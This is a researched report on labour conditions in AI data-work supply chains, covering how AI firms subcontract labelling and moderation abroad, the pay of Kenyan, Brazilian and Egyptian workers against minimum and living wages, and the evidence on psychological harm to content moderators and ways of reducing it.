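# Labour standards in AI supply chains: how pay, safety and mental-health protections are enforced across borders

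## How AI companies subcontract human work abroad

Labour standards in AI supply chains are the rules on pay, hours, safety and health that protect the people whose work goes into AI systems. Much of that work is data work, in which people produce, label, rate or filter data for AI. AI companies buy a large part of it from contractors, who often recruit in low-wage countries. The company that buys the work and sets its terms (the client, or "lead firm" in much of the literature) may therefore neither legally employ the workers nor have a presence in their country. The host country is where the worker does the work, and the headquarters country is where the client is incorporated or run.

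### Kinds of data work

AI models learn from examples, many of which people have to prepare. The simplest form of this work is labelling. A worker marks each figure in a street scene as a pedestrian or a cyclist, for instance, so that a self-driving car can learn to tell them apart. Even this takes judgement. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* describes labellers who had to decide whether a shirt's reflection in a mirror counts as clothing.

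Once a model can produce answers, workers score or rank them, and developers train the model towards the ones that people prefer. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 feature on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, describes a worker under the pseudonym Katya who did this for an unnamed chatbot. She read conversations with users who seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam, and judged whether the chatbot had followed instructions and struck the right tone.

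On Katya's previous project, several hundred people did expert writing. For each task, which took hours, they invented a question that a user might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer, and listed in detail the criteria that made it ideal.

Content moderators review user posts or model outputs and remove what breaks the rules. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, found Brazilians who checked posts and advertisements for Meta, many of them about politics or the floods that had hit the country. Other moderators spend their shifts reviewing depictions of killings and child abuse. Moderation is older than the current AI boom, but Tubaro (2025), in *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence*, explains that moderators now train the filtering algorithms, check their output and step in where they fail. Tubaro also describes "impersonation", a less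 familiar kind of data work in which a person quietly stands in for an AI system that cannot handle an unusual case.

### Ways of contracting the work

An AI company can hire data workers itself, making it both client and employer. Outsiders cannot tell how common this is. Developers rarely disclose whether they do data work in-house, according to Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a mapping that the Dutch research centre SOMO published in March 2026. Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to name the annotation services they used.

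The second route is through a business process outsourcing (BPO) firm, which employs workers, usually in an office, to do a client's work. The best-known example is Sama, a San Francisco company with offices in Nairobi that worked for Meta and OpenAI. It no longer takes on such work. In November, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that the company was winding down.

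A labour platform is a website or app that hands tasks to people it usually treats as self-employed. Clickworker, Mercor and Scale AI work this way. Platforms commonly pay by the task, and only if the client accepts the result. On Remotasks, a Scale AI platform, a timer ran while people worked, and unfinished tasks went back into a common pool. Former Scale employees told reporters that pay depended on how many annotators were available and how quickly the client needed the work, much like fares on a ride-hailing app. Whether these workers are self-employed depends on legal tests that consider more than the wording of the contract.

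In practice, these forms combine. Microsoft has for years hosted its own crowdwork system, the Universal Human Relevance System, which vendors such as Appen and Clickworker connect to. Someone who signs up with one of these vendors can end up working in Microsoft's system without a contract with Microsoft. Amazon sells access to human labour as a feature of its cloud. Customers who want people to review a model's output can use what Amazon advertises as more than 500,000 independent contractors, or choose an outside vendor from its marketplace. Amazon screens those vendors for data security, but Silva found no indication that it screens them for working conditions. A single company can also fit more than one category. Silva classes Appen as an outsourcing firm, while Dias calls it a platform. Both descriptions are reasonable, since Appen serves large clients under contract but relies on a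 crowd of "independent contributors".

### One job from client to worker

In April 2026, a Kenyan woman whom Arends (2026) calls Grace in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* was working nights for Sama on Meta's AI products. Meta bought the work from Sama, which employed Grace and set her wage at 30,000 Kenyan shillings a month before tax, about $230. Sama could pay her only out of what Meta paid it, so Meta also influenced her wage. Arends does not say how much Meta paid.

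Meta controlled the pace of work more directly. Its tracking system recorded Grace's daily productivity and even her bathroom breaks until she logged off at six in the morning. Meta also controlled the flow of tasks. Grace recalled that on the night a Swedish newspaper published an investigation into Meta's camera glasses, Meta emptied the queues at around midnight and no more tasks came through. She told Arends that everything was on Meta's software and apps. Sama added a biometric check-in and an attendance program.

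Sama, on the other hand, set the employment rules. It ran the office, offered the counselling, and carried out the redundancies under Kenya's Employment Act when Meta ended the contract that month. This is one worker's account, and neither company answered Arends's questions. If it is accurate, Sama was responsible for Grace's job under Kenyan law but controlled little of how she did it.

The Brazilian moderators whom Dias traced in 2023 and 2024 worked for Meta through Appen, with no office and no salary. They earned roughly ten US cents a post, or $3.50 for a completed hour of 40 posts, which left 90 seconds for each judgement. Often they received nothing. Under that pressure, some of them let ChatGPT judge the posts. Appen's terms barred them from discussing confidential matters in outside groups, and the training material was secret. Both companies declined to tell Dias how they calculated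 the pay, and a worker with a grievance could not establish who had set the rate.

Clients have influence over price in both models because contractors depend on clients more than clients depend on any one contractor. Silva found single clients that accounted for between 14 and 48 per cent of a contractor's revenue. Google accounted for about 30 per cent of Appen's revenue when it ended their contract in 2024, a year after US workers on the project won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google cited efficiency, and the timing alone does not prove that it ended the contract because of the raise. Any contractor that saw this happen would still hesitate to raise wages on its own.

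### The size and shape of the market

Silva's mapping is the broadest picture of which technology companies buy data work from which suppliers. Crunchbase, a commercial database of companies, listed almost 500 firms in AI data collection and labelling. Using press reports, union statements and company publications, Silva identified at least 30 that supplied data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Nvidia. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Twenty of the 30 are headquartered in the United States, although much of the labour takes place elsewhere. The count is a minimum because it relies on public information.

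Some clients own part of their contractors. Meta announced in June 2025 that it would buy 49 per cent of Scale AI, and at least nine other data work companies have taken investment from one of the five. It is harder for a client with a large stake in a contractor to argue that it has no responsibility for the contractor's working conditions.

*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) came out of a seven-month project by academics, a data rights organisation and leaders of the African Content Moderators Union. Union members listed the companies they knew, and the group added offices and clients from corporate websites. They identified 17 firms, six of them headquartered in Africa, with operations in 43 of the continent's 55 countries. The firms work mainly for North American and European clients, though the group found client data for only seven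 firms. Some firms' websites are also misleading because they describe the business as "call centre services", and a moderator's contract may list the job as "customer service representative".

The same team sent a questionnaire through the union's network and received 81 responses. Every question was optional, so the totals vary:

| Subject | Responses |
|---|---|
| Contract length | 15 of 63 had contracts under three months; 7 had none |
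| Working day | 27 of 61 had contracts for more than eight hours; 38 of 62 worked that long |
| Monthly pay | 47 of 58 earned $500 or less |
| Reported problems | 54 of 63 named high emotional stress; 52 feared reprisal for speaking up |

Pidoux and colleagues do not claim that their sample is representative, and it is not. Of the 66 respondents who gave a location, 62 were in Kenya. Of the 68 who named an employer, 48 had worked for Sama, and Sama workers reported 14 of the 15 shortest contracts. Most respondents had lost or left their jobs, and the union that recruited them was campaigning against the industry. The survey is good evidence of what a group of mostly former Sama moderators experienced, but much weaker evidence of conditions for labellers in Lagos or Antananarivo.

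### How the work is changing

By 2026 expert work was the fastest-moving part of the market, because computers cannot automatically check work such as a financial analysis or an advertisement. They can check whether code runs, which lets models learn programming by trial and error. For work without such a test, AI companies have paid professionals to write detailed criteria, like those Katya drew up. Mercor began in 2023 by matching technology companies with engineers abroad, and switched to supplying experts when AI developers kept asking for them. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) describes how it now places doctors, lawyers and social workers in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays more than $4 million a day to 30,000 contractors.

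That figure casts doubt on the usual estimates of the industry's size. At that rate, Mercor alone would pay over $1.4 billion a year. One market research firm valued the whole data labelling market at $1.2 billion in 2024, and another, using a wider definition, at $3.77 billion.

Expert work pays far better than labelling, but the contracts offer little more security. One worker, Katya, answered a recruiter's advertisement for work paying at least $45 an hour. It led her to Mercor, which put her on a project for a customer the managers called only "the client". She had to install monitoring software. She was saving for the deposit on a flat when the project stopped, two days after she started, and some days later a supervisor announced that it was over.

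It is harder to say how much simple labelling is now done by software. Algorithms do part of the sorting that moderators once did by hand, and the Brazilian moderators show that workers will automate a badly paid task themselves if they can. Yet in August, *An AI job boom?* (Yang, 2026) still described the global workforce in data work as expanding. Expert work seems to have boomed alongside the lower-paid work without replacing it.

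### Labour law and national borders

Labour law is mostly territorial. A state's rules on wages, hours and safety apply to work done within its borders, and its inspectors have no power to inspect workplaces abroad. There are exceptions, such as for staff temporarily posted abroad, but sending a task over the internet does not extend the client's home law to the worker who does it. California's minimum wage protects an employee who labels images in San Francisco, but not a person in Nairobi who labels the next batch for the same client. Kenyan law does protect the worker in Nairobi, but it applies first to the local employer, and the client may have no staff or property in Kenya against which the authorities could enforce an order.

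*Fragmented Responsibility* (2026), which the Aapti Institute wrote for the German development agency GIZ, calls the result an accountability vacuum and argues that companies created it deliberately. Lower wages would explain much of the outsourcing even without such intent, and the effect on workers is the same either way. Host countries also have reasons not to enforce labour standards strictly. Labour advocates in Nairobi told Arends that the government neglects enforcement because it wants the investment. Companies can also withdraw, as Remotasks did when it dropped its Kenyan workers, some of whom were still owed wages. Settling who counts as an employee is not enough to protect workers either. Tubaro points out that outsourced workers face poor conditions whatever their status, and that national rules for platforms may miss much of the supply chain.

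The standards of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency founded in 1919 in which governments, employers and unions negotiate together, come closest to a common standard. Its conventions, including one from 2026 on platform work, are treaties that bind the states that ratify them. Its 1998 declaration on fundamental principles and rights at work, amended in 2022, commits every member state, whether or not it has ratified the related conventions. The declaration covers freedom of association and collective bargaining, the end of forced labour, the abolition of child labour, freedom from discrimination and, since the amendment, a safe and healthy working environment, which matters greatly for moderators. It does not include a minimum or living wage. Because the duties fall on states, the ILO can examine a government's record and press it to change, but cannot fine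 a client or order a contractor to pay.

Enforcing a rule on pay, safety or mental health depends on who has power over the company that must follow it. A Kenyan labour inspector has some power over an outsourcing firm in Nairobi, and a court may have some over the firm's client. A large client has a great deal of power over its contractors if it chooses to use it.

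## Pay: what standard applies and what workers receive

Enforcing a pay rule requires knowing which standard applies and which pay figure to compare with it. Accounts of data workers' pay mix two standards, the legal minimum wage and the living wage, with two pay figures, the rate a company quotes and what a worker earns per hour actually worked. The same job can look adequate or poor depending on which are compared.

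### Four measures of pay

The Kenya Gazette's *Regulation of Wages (General) (Amendment) Order, 2026*, which took effect on 1 May, sets separate minimum wages for 15 groups of occupations in three types of area. In Nairobi, a general labourer must earn at least 18,047 Kenyan shillings (KSh) a month and a general clerk or receptionist KSh 27,797, both before any housing allowance. Outside the towns, the labourer's minimum is KSh 9,268. Data labelling is not on the list, so an employer can argue for the labourer's rate and a worker for the clerk's, which is nearly KSh 10,000 higher in Nairobi. The minimum is also higher for a Nairobi receptionist hired by the hour, at KSh 250 an hour, than for one hired by the month, whose rate comes to about KSh 143 an hour over a 45-hour week.

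A living wage is pay for a normal working week that covers a basic but decent standard of living where the worker lives. Companies have no general legal duty to pay it, though some promise to. The Global Living Wage Coalition (GLWC) publishes estimates using a method developed by Richard and Martha Anker. GLWC's *Living Wage for Lake Naivasha, Kenya* estimates that a family of five needed KSh 56,762 a month in 2025. With 1.69 workers per family, each worker needed to take home about KSh 33,600. Adding tax and other payroll deductions gives a monthly living wage of KSh 40,655, or $315. The estimate is for urban Kenya outside the big cities, and Nairobi is probably more expensive.

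Self-employed workers need more than this because they pay their own social security and work costs, such as internet access, and spend time looking for tasks. *Living Wage Info Session* (2024), from WageIndicator, a foundation that collects wage data, describes an hourly "living tariff" that allows for these extras.

The quoted rate is what a recruiter or platform advertises, and it often covers only the time spent on tasks. Effective hourly pay takes in the rest:

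effective hourly pay = total pay ÷ (paid hours + unpaid hours)

A worker who is paid $5 an hour for 40 hours, and spends another 15 unpaid hours on training, tests and waiting for tasks, earns $200 for 55 hours. That is $3.64 an hour, 27 per cent below the quoted rate. If the client also rejects a tenth of the work and pays nothing for it, total pay falls to $180 and effective pay to $3.27 an hour.

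Salaried office workers can also work unpaid hours. Fairwork (2025), a research project based in Oxford and Berlin that rates companies on working conditions, interviewed 32 current and recent Sama workers in Kenya and Uganda. The workers said that time spent reaching targets, correcting tasks, and attending meetings or wellness sessions could go unpaid, even when it was compulsory. Sama responded by changing its overtime policy to count compulsory activities as paid working time.

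### The OpenAI–Sama contract

Clients and contractors rarely disclose what the contractors charge. Sama's work for OpenAI in 2021 and 2022 is an exception. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and on interviews with four Sama employees.

In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, for labelling passages that described sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels to build a detector that would filter toxic text out of ChatGPT. Around three dozen workers in Kenya did the labelling.

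OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. Most of the workers were junior labellers on a basic salary of KSh 21,000 a month, then about $170. They also received around $70 a month because the material was explicit, and could earn commission for speed and accuracy. After tax they took home at least $1.32 an hour, or up to $1.44 if they exceeded every target. The senior labellers who checked their work could take home up to $2. Workers therefore took home 11 to 16 per cent of the hourly rate OpenAI agreed to pay. The minimum wage for a Nairobi receptionist was $1.52 an hour at the time, but that is before tax, so the junior labellers' pay fell short of it by less than the difference between these figures.

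Sama disputed some of these figures. It said workers earned $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, which would be 12 to 30 per cent of the $12.50 price, but declined to say which jobs paid the most. It also said the workload was 70 passages per nine-hour shift, while three employees remembered 150 to 250. Sama said the price was higher than workers' pay because it covered all the company's costs, including infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders.

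That explanation is reasonable, since no contractor can pay out the whole price as wages, but without a breakdown of the costs, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the difference was profit. OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health provision. As with Meta and Grace's wage, the client's price limited what Sama could pay, but in this case the price left room for higher wages. Doubling a junior labeller's take-home pay would have cost little more than a tenth of the price.

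The arrangement collapsed in February 2022, after Sama began a separate pilot to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI. Sama delivered 1,400 images for $787.50, and a billing document listed some under OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had asked for illegal categories only after the work began. OpenAI said there had been a miscommunication and that it had never wanted such images and had not opened them. Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI eight months early. Employees told Perrigo that managers instead attributed the cancellation to a press investigation into Sama's moderation work for Facebook. Most of the team moved to lower-paid projects without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs.

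### What workers earn now

Grace, the night-shift worker Arends interviewed, earned KSh 30,000 a month before tax until Sama made her redundant in April 2026. Fairwork reports that Sama raised its minimum salary in Kenya to KSh 30,805 in August 2025, so she may have rounded the figure. The new wage order came into force two weeks after she was made redundant, and WageIndicator's *Minimum Wage* (2026) gives the labourer's rate that applied until then.

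| Benchmark | KSh a month | Grace's pay as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| General labourer, Nairobi, before May 2026 | 16,114 | 186% |
| General labourer, Nairobi, from May 2026 | 18,047 | 166% |
| Clerk or receptionist, Nairobi, from May 2026 | 27,797 | 108% |
| Living wage, Lake Naivasha, 2025 | 40,655 | 74% |

Grace's pay exceeded even the new minimum for a receptionist, although adding a housing allowance to that minimum could eliminate the difference. Her pay was still about a quarter below the living wage for a cheaper part of the country. She told Arends that the money was not really enough but kept her from being totally broke.

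In 2023 Sama promised to pay a living wage calculated by the Anker method. Fairwork found that Sama's calculation left dependants out of the food costs, although food is typically the largest expense for poorer households. The August 2025 increase, from KSh 30,120, was 2.3 per cent. Workers in both Kenya and Uganda described living hand to mouth, and some relied on loans. Sama refused Fairwork access to its sites and permission for a company-wide survey, so the researchers recruited through unions, worker organisations, other contacts and a public call on social media. People with grievances were probably more likely to come forward, but this does not affect the salary floors.

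Monthly salary figures also leave out unpaid gaps between contracts. Sama's workers described being "benched", which meant waiting unpaid to learn whether the company would renew their contracts. A worker paid the KSh 30,805 floor and benched for two months of the year would average KSh 25,671 a month over the year.

WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports a survey of 57 Kenyan data workers conducted around the time of the Sama redundancies. The Data Labelers Association, which represents such workers, was a partner in the survey and recruited the respondents through its own channels, according to WageIndicator's *Pay survey for data workers in Kenya*. In the month before the survey, women earned an average of KSh 21,850 from their main platform or outsourcing firm, and men KSh 26,107. When pay was adjusted for hours, 94 per cent of the women but only 72 per cent of the men earned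 at least the minimum wage for similar jobs. The most likely explanation is that many men reached their higher totals by working very long hours, up to 229 paid hours in the month.

Only two in ten men earned the living tariff, and none of the women did. The women also averaged 20 hours of unpaid work a month. The sample had roughly 30 or fewer people of each sex, so one person's answer changes the share earning the living tariff by three or four percentage points.

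*Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger survey of platform workers. The researchers posted their questionnaire as a task on two labour platforms, Microworkers and Clickworker, between May and September 2024, and received 639 complete responses and about 300 partial ones. Respondents earned an average of $58.76 a month from platform work. The researchers compare this with a monthly minimum wage of about $147, which is misleading because respondents spent only 12.3 hours a week on the platforms and nearly half had another job.

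The Egyptian workers earned $1.22 an hour, somewhat more than the national average of $1.01, but they struggled to find enough work and to find it regularly. Nearly half had made less than $30 in the previous month, and for many, income varied widely from month to month. Yet three in four depended on the platforms to pay their bills.

### Why pay rules fail to bind

Minimum wage laws generally cover employees, so no legal minimum applies to platform workers' effective pay as long as they count as self-employed. Raymond and colleagues conclude that Egypt's 2025 labour law leaves platform workers outside its minimum wage for this reason. Workers in the United States have challenged their self-employed status in court.

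Where a minimum wage does apply, piece rates make it hard to check whether workers receive it. At the rate Dias found in Brazil, $3.50 for 40 posts, a moderator who needs two minutes per post instead of the expected 90 seconds earns $2.63 an hour instead of $3.50. Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of the Data Labelers Association, told WageIndicator about a platform that offered far less, 30 US cents for 1,000 tasks. To earn the hourly minimum for a Nairobi labourer, about $1.25, a person would have to complete more than one task every second.

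When a client rejects a finished task, the worker's effective pay falls. Raymond and colleagues describe clients who accept or reject work in seemingly arbitrary ways, and recommend that platforms limit this power. To compare these earnings with a minimum wage, an inspector would need to know how long each task took, including the rejected ones, and the platform holds that information.

Payment can also arrive late and incomplete. One Egyptian worker said Clickworker held earnings from Microsoft's crowdwork system for 39 days before sending them to PayPal. The worker then waited until the start of the next month to move the money to a card, which cost 120 Egyptian pounds to set up, plus further fees. In the same survey, 120 people had used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to get their money. Exchange rates also change, so a dollar rate that is above the local minimum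 wage on the day of the work may be below it by the time the worker converts the payment.

The price a client pays can keep an outsourcing firm from paying lawful wages. If the client cuts the price per item, the contractor must accept a smaller profit, demand more items per hour or underpay. A labour inspector can penalise the contractor for underpaying but cannot raise the price, and a client's supplier code can require lawful wages without committing the client to a price that covers them. Because prices are usually confidential, nobody knows how often they are too low for a contractor to comply, though OpenAI's price of $12.50 was high enough.

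### The argument from local alternatives

Sama defended its pay by comparing it with other pay in Kenya. In 2023, as BigDATAwire reported, the company said that it paid KSh 26,600 to 40,000 a month, which it described as more than double the Kenyan minimum wage and well above a living wage. It also told CBS News that its pay was fair for the region. The argument behind this defence has four premises:

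1. The job pays more than the other jobs open to the worker.
2. Living costs differ between countries, so local pay is the right comparison.
3. Workers accept the terms freely.
4. If clients had to pay much more, they would move or automate the work, and the workers would lose by it.

From these, defenders conclude that the pay is fair even if it is a small fraction of what an American would earn.

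How well the job pays depends on which alternative it is compared with. Sama's 2025 salary floor is 3.3 times the current minimum for a rural labourer and 1.7 times that for a labourer in Nairobi, but only 1.1 times that for a receptionist there. Office work is the better comparison because most of the Kenyans in WageIndicator's survey had degrees. Receptionists also do not have to read descriptions of child abuse. However, a legal minimum for receptionists is of little use to a graduate who cannot find such a job, and about 12 per cent of young Kenyans are unemployed, on the World Bank estimate that Fairwork cites.

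Workers have most directly attacked the premise about living costs. Naftali Wambalo, who worked for Sama, objected on CBS News to the idea that $2 is enough for a Kenyan doing a job that would pay $30 in the United States. Lower pay in a cheaper country is defensible in principle if the difference in prices is real, and living wage estimates allow for it by using local prices. Sama equated its salaries with an American wage of $30 to $45 an hour. For that to be true, a dollar would have to buy about 25 times as much in Kenya as in the United States, unless Sama meant only a similar position on the local pay scale. Measured against local costs, Sama's 2025 pay floor was 24 per cent below GLWC's living wage estimate.

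On whether workers accept the pay freely, critics point out that those with few options are in no position to bargain. Faith (a pseudonym), a Sama annotator, told Fairwork that when people complained about salaries or hours, managers said they could quit and reminded them how many others wanted the job. Defenders reply that Sama did not create Kenya's shortage of jobs and that offering another job harms nobody. This answers the charge that the contractor forces people to work for it, but it does not justify unpaid hours, which lower workers' effective pay below the rate they agreed to.

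Raising wages does risk losing the work. When Sama told the labellers that it was ending the OpenAI contract to protect them from disturbing material, they replied that the job was how they provided for their families. Perrigo's account shows how much losing a contract can hurt workers, but that dispute was over content and publicity, so it doesn't show how a client would respond to higher wages. If a pay standard applied to the client wherever it bought the work, an individual contractor would take less risk by raising wages, but the client could still automate the work.

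Even if all four premises are true, they show only that workers are better off with the job than without it. Critics object that a deal can benefit both sides and still give one too little of the gain. Defenders answer that outsiders have no agreed way to work out the right share. A living wage avoids that dispute because it depends on what a household needs, regardless of what the client earns from the work. Grace would have needed about KSh 10,700 more a month, or a little over $80, to reach GLWC's estimate.

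## Psychological harm as a workplace safety matter

Sama paid the labellers on its OpenAI contract about $70 extra a month because the material was explicit. A bonus may make a dangerous job more acceptable without making it safer. Workplace safety rules generally require employers to look for hazards and reduce them before anyone falls ill, however well the job pays.

A psychosocial hazard is a feature of work that can injure mental health. In content moderation, the obvious hazard is the material itself. A Barcelona court that examined the job in 2024 also counted the pace, the workload, conflicting demands and the need to hide emotions, according to the legal commentary *Síndrome de burnout de moderador de contenidos en línea* (Igartua Miró, 2024). Some of these hazards also affect labellers who never see a violent image.

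Employers can respond with safety measures that reduce exposure, such as sending moderators fewer disturbing videos, or with welfare measures that help people cope with what they have already seen, such as counselling. In outsourced work, different companies often control the two. Grace worked in Meta's software on tasks from Meta's queues, while Sama provided the counsellors. A contractor in Sama's position can improve counselling on its own, but it needs the client's agreement to change the tools, the queue or the pace.

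### Evidence that the work makes people ill

A psychiatrist in Nairobi diagnosed more than 140 former Facebook moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and other conditions. Stockwell (2024), in *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*, identifies him as Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital. The moderators' lawyers filed his reports in December 2024 as part of a lawsuit against Meta and Sama. The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean* describes the PTSD as severe and lists generalised anxiety and major depression among the other diagnoses. In an affidavit that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes, Kanyanya said many of the moderators were still in "a precarious emotional state" about a year after they stopped the work.

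A psychiatrist's examination is better evidence of illness than a questionnaire. A PTSD diagnosis also includes a judgement about cause, because the patient must have experienced trauma, which can include repeated exposure to details of traumatic events at work. But people who sue over an illness are more likely to be ill than their colleagues. Nobody had examined these moderators before they started, and there was no comparison group, such as call centre workers in the same city. Many of the moderators had also lost their jobs, which can itself cause depression and anxiety. The reports are strong evidence that the claimants were ill and some evidence that moderation caused their illness, but they cannot show what share of all moderators became ill.

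Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, sent an anonymous questionnaire to the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that serves the entertainment industry, and 160 (80 per cent) replied. Their earlier research had used an open online survey, which could not confirm that respondents were moderators and which traumatised moderators may have been more likely to answer.

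| Result | Open online survey | Single company |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate to severe psychological distress | 34.6% | 24.4% |
| Score associated with clinical depression | 47.6% | 33.8% |
| Low wellbeing | 27.4% | 28.8% |

The lower rates of distress at the single company suggest that self-selection inflated the earlier figures. However, its moderators were also younger and had averaged 21 months in the role, compared with 52 in the open survey. Their work may also have been milder than Facebook moderation, since 44 per cent of them saw distressing material less than once a month or never. Even so, a larger share of them were in moderate to severe distress than the 17.2 per cent found in a study of students.

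Moderators who saw distressing material every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point scale of psychological distress than those who saw it weekly or monthly, after adjustment for age, sex, location and time in the job. This is consistent with the material causing harm, but the questionnaire asked about content that the moderators themselves found distressing, and someone who is already unwell may find more of it distressing. The survey also covered only current staff, so it missed anyone who became ill and left.

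The main evidence on the other side comes from TaskUs, an outsourcing firm. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) tracked 311 of its moderators, most of them in Southeast Asia and India, who took part in a resilience training programme. Their average score for secondary traumatic stress (trauma symptoms from exposure to other people's suffering) was 21.1 in the first three months of employment and 21.2 after about a year, both in the questionnaire's low range. Burnout rose slightly and resilience fell slightly.

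These results show that a group of moderators can do graphic work for a year without average trauma scores getting worse, but there was no control group to test whether the training was responsible. The researchers, all TaskUs employees, argued that withholding support from some moderators would be unethical. TaskUs also screens applicants for psychological resilience, and everyone in the sample had stayed at least five months. Only 131 people supplied data at the last stage, and the researchers could not tell whether the others had left the company, skipped the survey or joined too late.

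Research on similar jobs makes harm to moderators more plausible. *A model for secondary traumatic stress following workplace exposure to traumatic material* (Woodhams and Duran, 2024) cites a survey in which a quarter of the staff of a US task force on internet crimes against children reported high levels of secondary traumatic stress. Some of those investigators also dealt directly with victims or offenders, which moderators do not.

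Interviews give a better picture of the other hazards, particularly pace. The Aapti Institute wrote GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026) from expert interviews and consultations in Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia. The report also draws on interviews that the labour rights group Equidem published in 2025. Workers described losing bonuses worth 50 to 70 per cent of their total pay when they missed targets. In the Philippines, whole teams could lose days off if one member fell behind. Workers experience these rules first-hand, so their accounts are good evidence of how the pressure operates. Neither Equidem's interviews nor the consultations can establish how common mental illness is, or separate the effect of the targets from that of the images.

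### Reducing exposure

Safety specialists prefer removing a hazard to relying on workers to protect themselves. For moderation, the strongest control is software that deletes disturbing material before anyone sees it, and platforms already remove most prohibited content this way. But human moderators still assess between 700 and 2,000 less clear-cut cases a day, according to an estimate cited in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026). People must also label examples to train the software, as Sama's workers did for OpenAI, so automation shifts some of the exposure to other workers.

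A weaker option is to make the images less vivid. Meta lets moderators blur them or view them in greyscale, although it publishes little about how this works, and access varies between moderators. Early research by Sarridis, Spangenberg and colleagues (2023), *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters*, found that blurring reduced viewers' negative feelings by about 26 per cent but made images much harder to interpret. Participants were more willing to use partial blurring.

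In *Regressor-Guided Image Editing Shifts Emotion and Disengagement Timing in Social Media* (2025), greyscale made images less arousing, but viewers rated the grey versions further from emotionally neutral than any others. Karunakaran and Ramakrishnan tested greyscale and blurring on working moderators, who reviewed unaltered images for two weeks and altered ones for the next two. Greyscale improved the moderators' positive mood, while blurring lowered it and frustrated them. Neither changed their negative mood. Because the participants saw both versions, they could guess what the researchers hoped to find.

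Lewitzka and colleagues avoided this problem in the first of two experiments. They recruited 309 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a labour platform, and randomly assigned them to see 32 images unaltered, blurred or in greyscale. Most of the images showed disturbing subjects such as corpses, torture and animal abuse, and participants judged whether each one broke Facebook's rules. Afterwards, all three groups felt worse and more anxious by about the same amount. The participants then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind involuntarily. The differences between the groups in how often this happened were too small to distinguish from chance.

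In the second experiment, 365 people chose how to view the images, as Meta's moderators can. The 110 who picked blur or greyscale averaged 8.8 unwanted memories, compared with 9.2 for everyone else, but found them more distressing. This may be because more sensitive people chose the altered images. Most of the 110 still believed the alteration had softened the impact. A company that judged these tools by asking moderators whether they helped could therefore overestimate the benefit.

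One possible explanation is that people imagine what they cannot see. Participants who saw blurred images said they tried hard to picture the missing details, but the experiments did not establish this as the cause. Altering the images did not noticeably reduce accuracy, the main worry of those who chose the originals.

Only about 6 per cent of the participants had moderation experience. They saw no videos, did not work to the usual time limits, and answered questions only about immediate effects. They also could not adjust the blur. In a separate study by Das and colleagues, people who could adjust the blur with a slider ended in a better mood than those who saw unblurred images. Adjustable tools deserve further trials, but a client has little basis for treating a simple blur or greyscale button as adequate protection.

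Limits on exposure have more support. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, people who saw distressing material weekly or monthly were hardly more distressed than those who saw it less often. If exposure caused the distress, moving moderators from daily to weekly exposure would bring most of the benefit, though no trial has confirmed this. A limit also works only if the client supplies enough other tasks to fill the rest of moderators' hours.

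Spence and DeMarco recommend rotating moderators between types of content and making breaks compulsory, based on evidence from other high-exposure jobs. Rotation reduces each person's exposure but exposes more people to the material. Breaks help only if workers can take them without being penalised. According to GIZ, wellness breaks in Indonesia count against productivity scores or have to be made up through unpaid overtime. TaskUs paid for wellness time during shifts, and attendance at its sessions was 80 to 90 per cent.

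How moderators spend their breaks may also matter. Cook, Cai and Wohn showed moderators cute or awe-inspiring pictures and videos during breaks, and those with more than two years' experience reported higher stress.

### Counselling, clinical care and secrecy

Even with good controls, some moderators will need treatment. The evidence on workplace counselling is mixed. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used the wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma than those who did not, but similar levels of general distress. Of the moderators, 61 per cent said the service made them feel heard or valued, and 40 per cent thought it improved their mental health. Comparing users with non-users may underestimate the benefits of counselling, because people who already feel unwell have more reason to seek it.

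Workers may also distrust the support they are offered. Nearly a third of the moderators in the survey had at least some concern about confidentiality, and they were more distressed than the rest. The survey cannot show whether the worry added to their distress or the distress made them more wary. Grace told Arends that when Sama made her redundant, the only support it offered was "wellness", from counsellors who spent their lunch breaks with top management. That does not prove that any counsellor passed on what workers said, but a worker who suspects it will be reluctant to admit to symptoms, especially if managers decide whose contract to renew. GIZ's informants reported that fear of reprisals kept workers away from in-house counselling, and that group sessions in Indonesia were too generic to address trauma.

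Independent care would mean a clinician whom the worker chooses and who reports to neither the contractor nor the client. Outsourced moderators often cannot afford one. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), a study of mental health in AI testing, describes a contract moderator who had no adequate health insurance and asked full-time employees for money to see her psychiatrist. The study also found that some moderators avoided therapists for fear of traumatising the therapists. This is a reason to provide specialists who know the work, but participants in GIZ's African consultation said such specialists were lacking.

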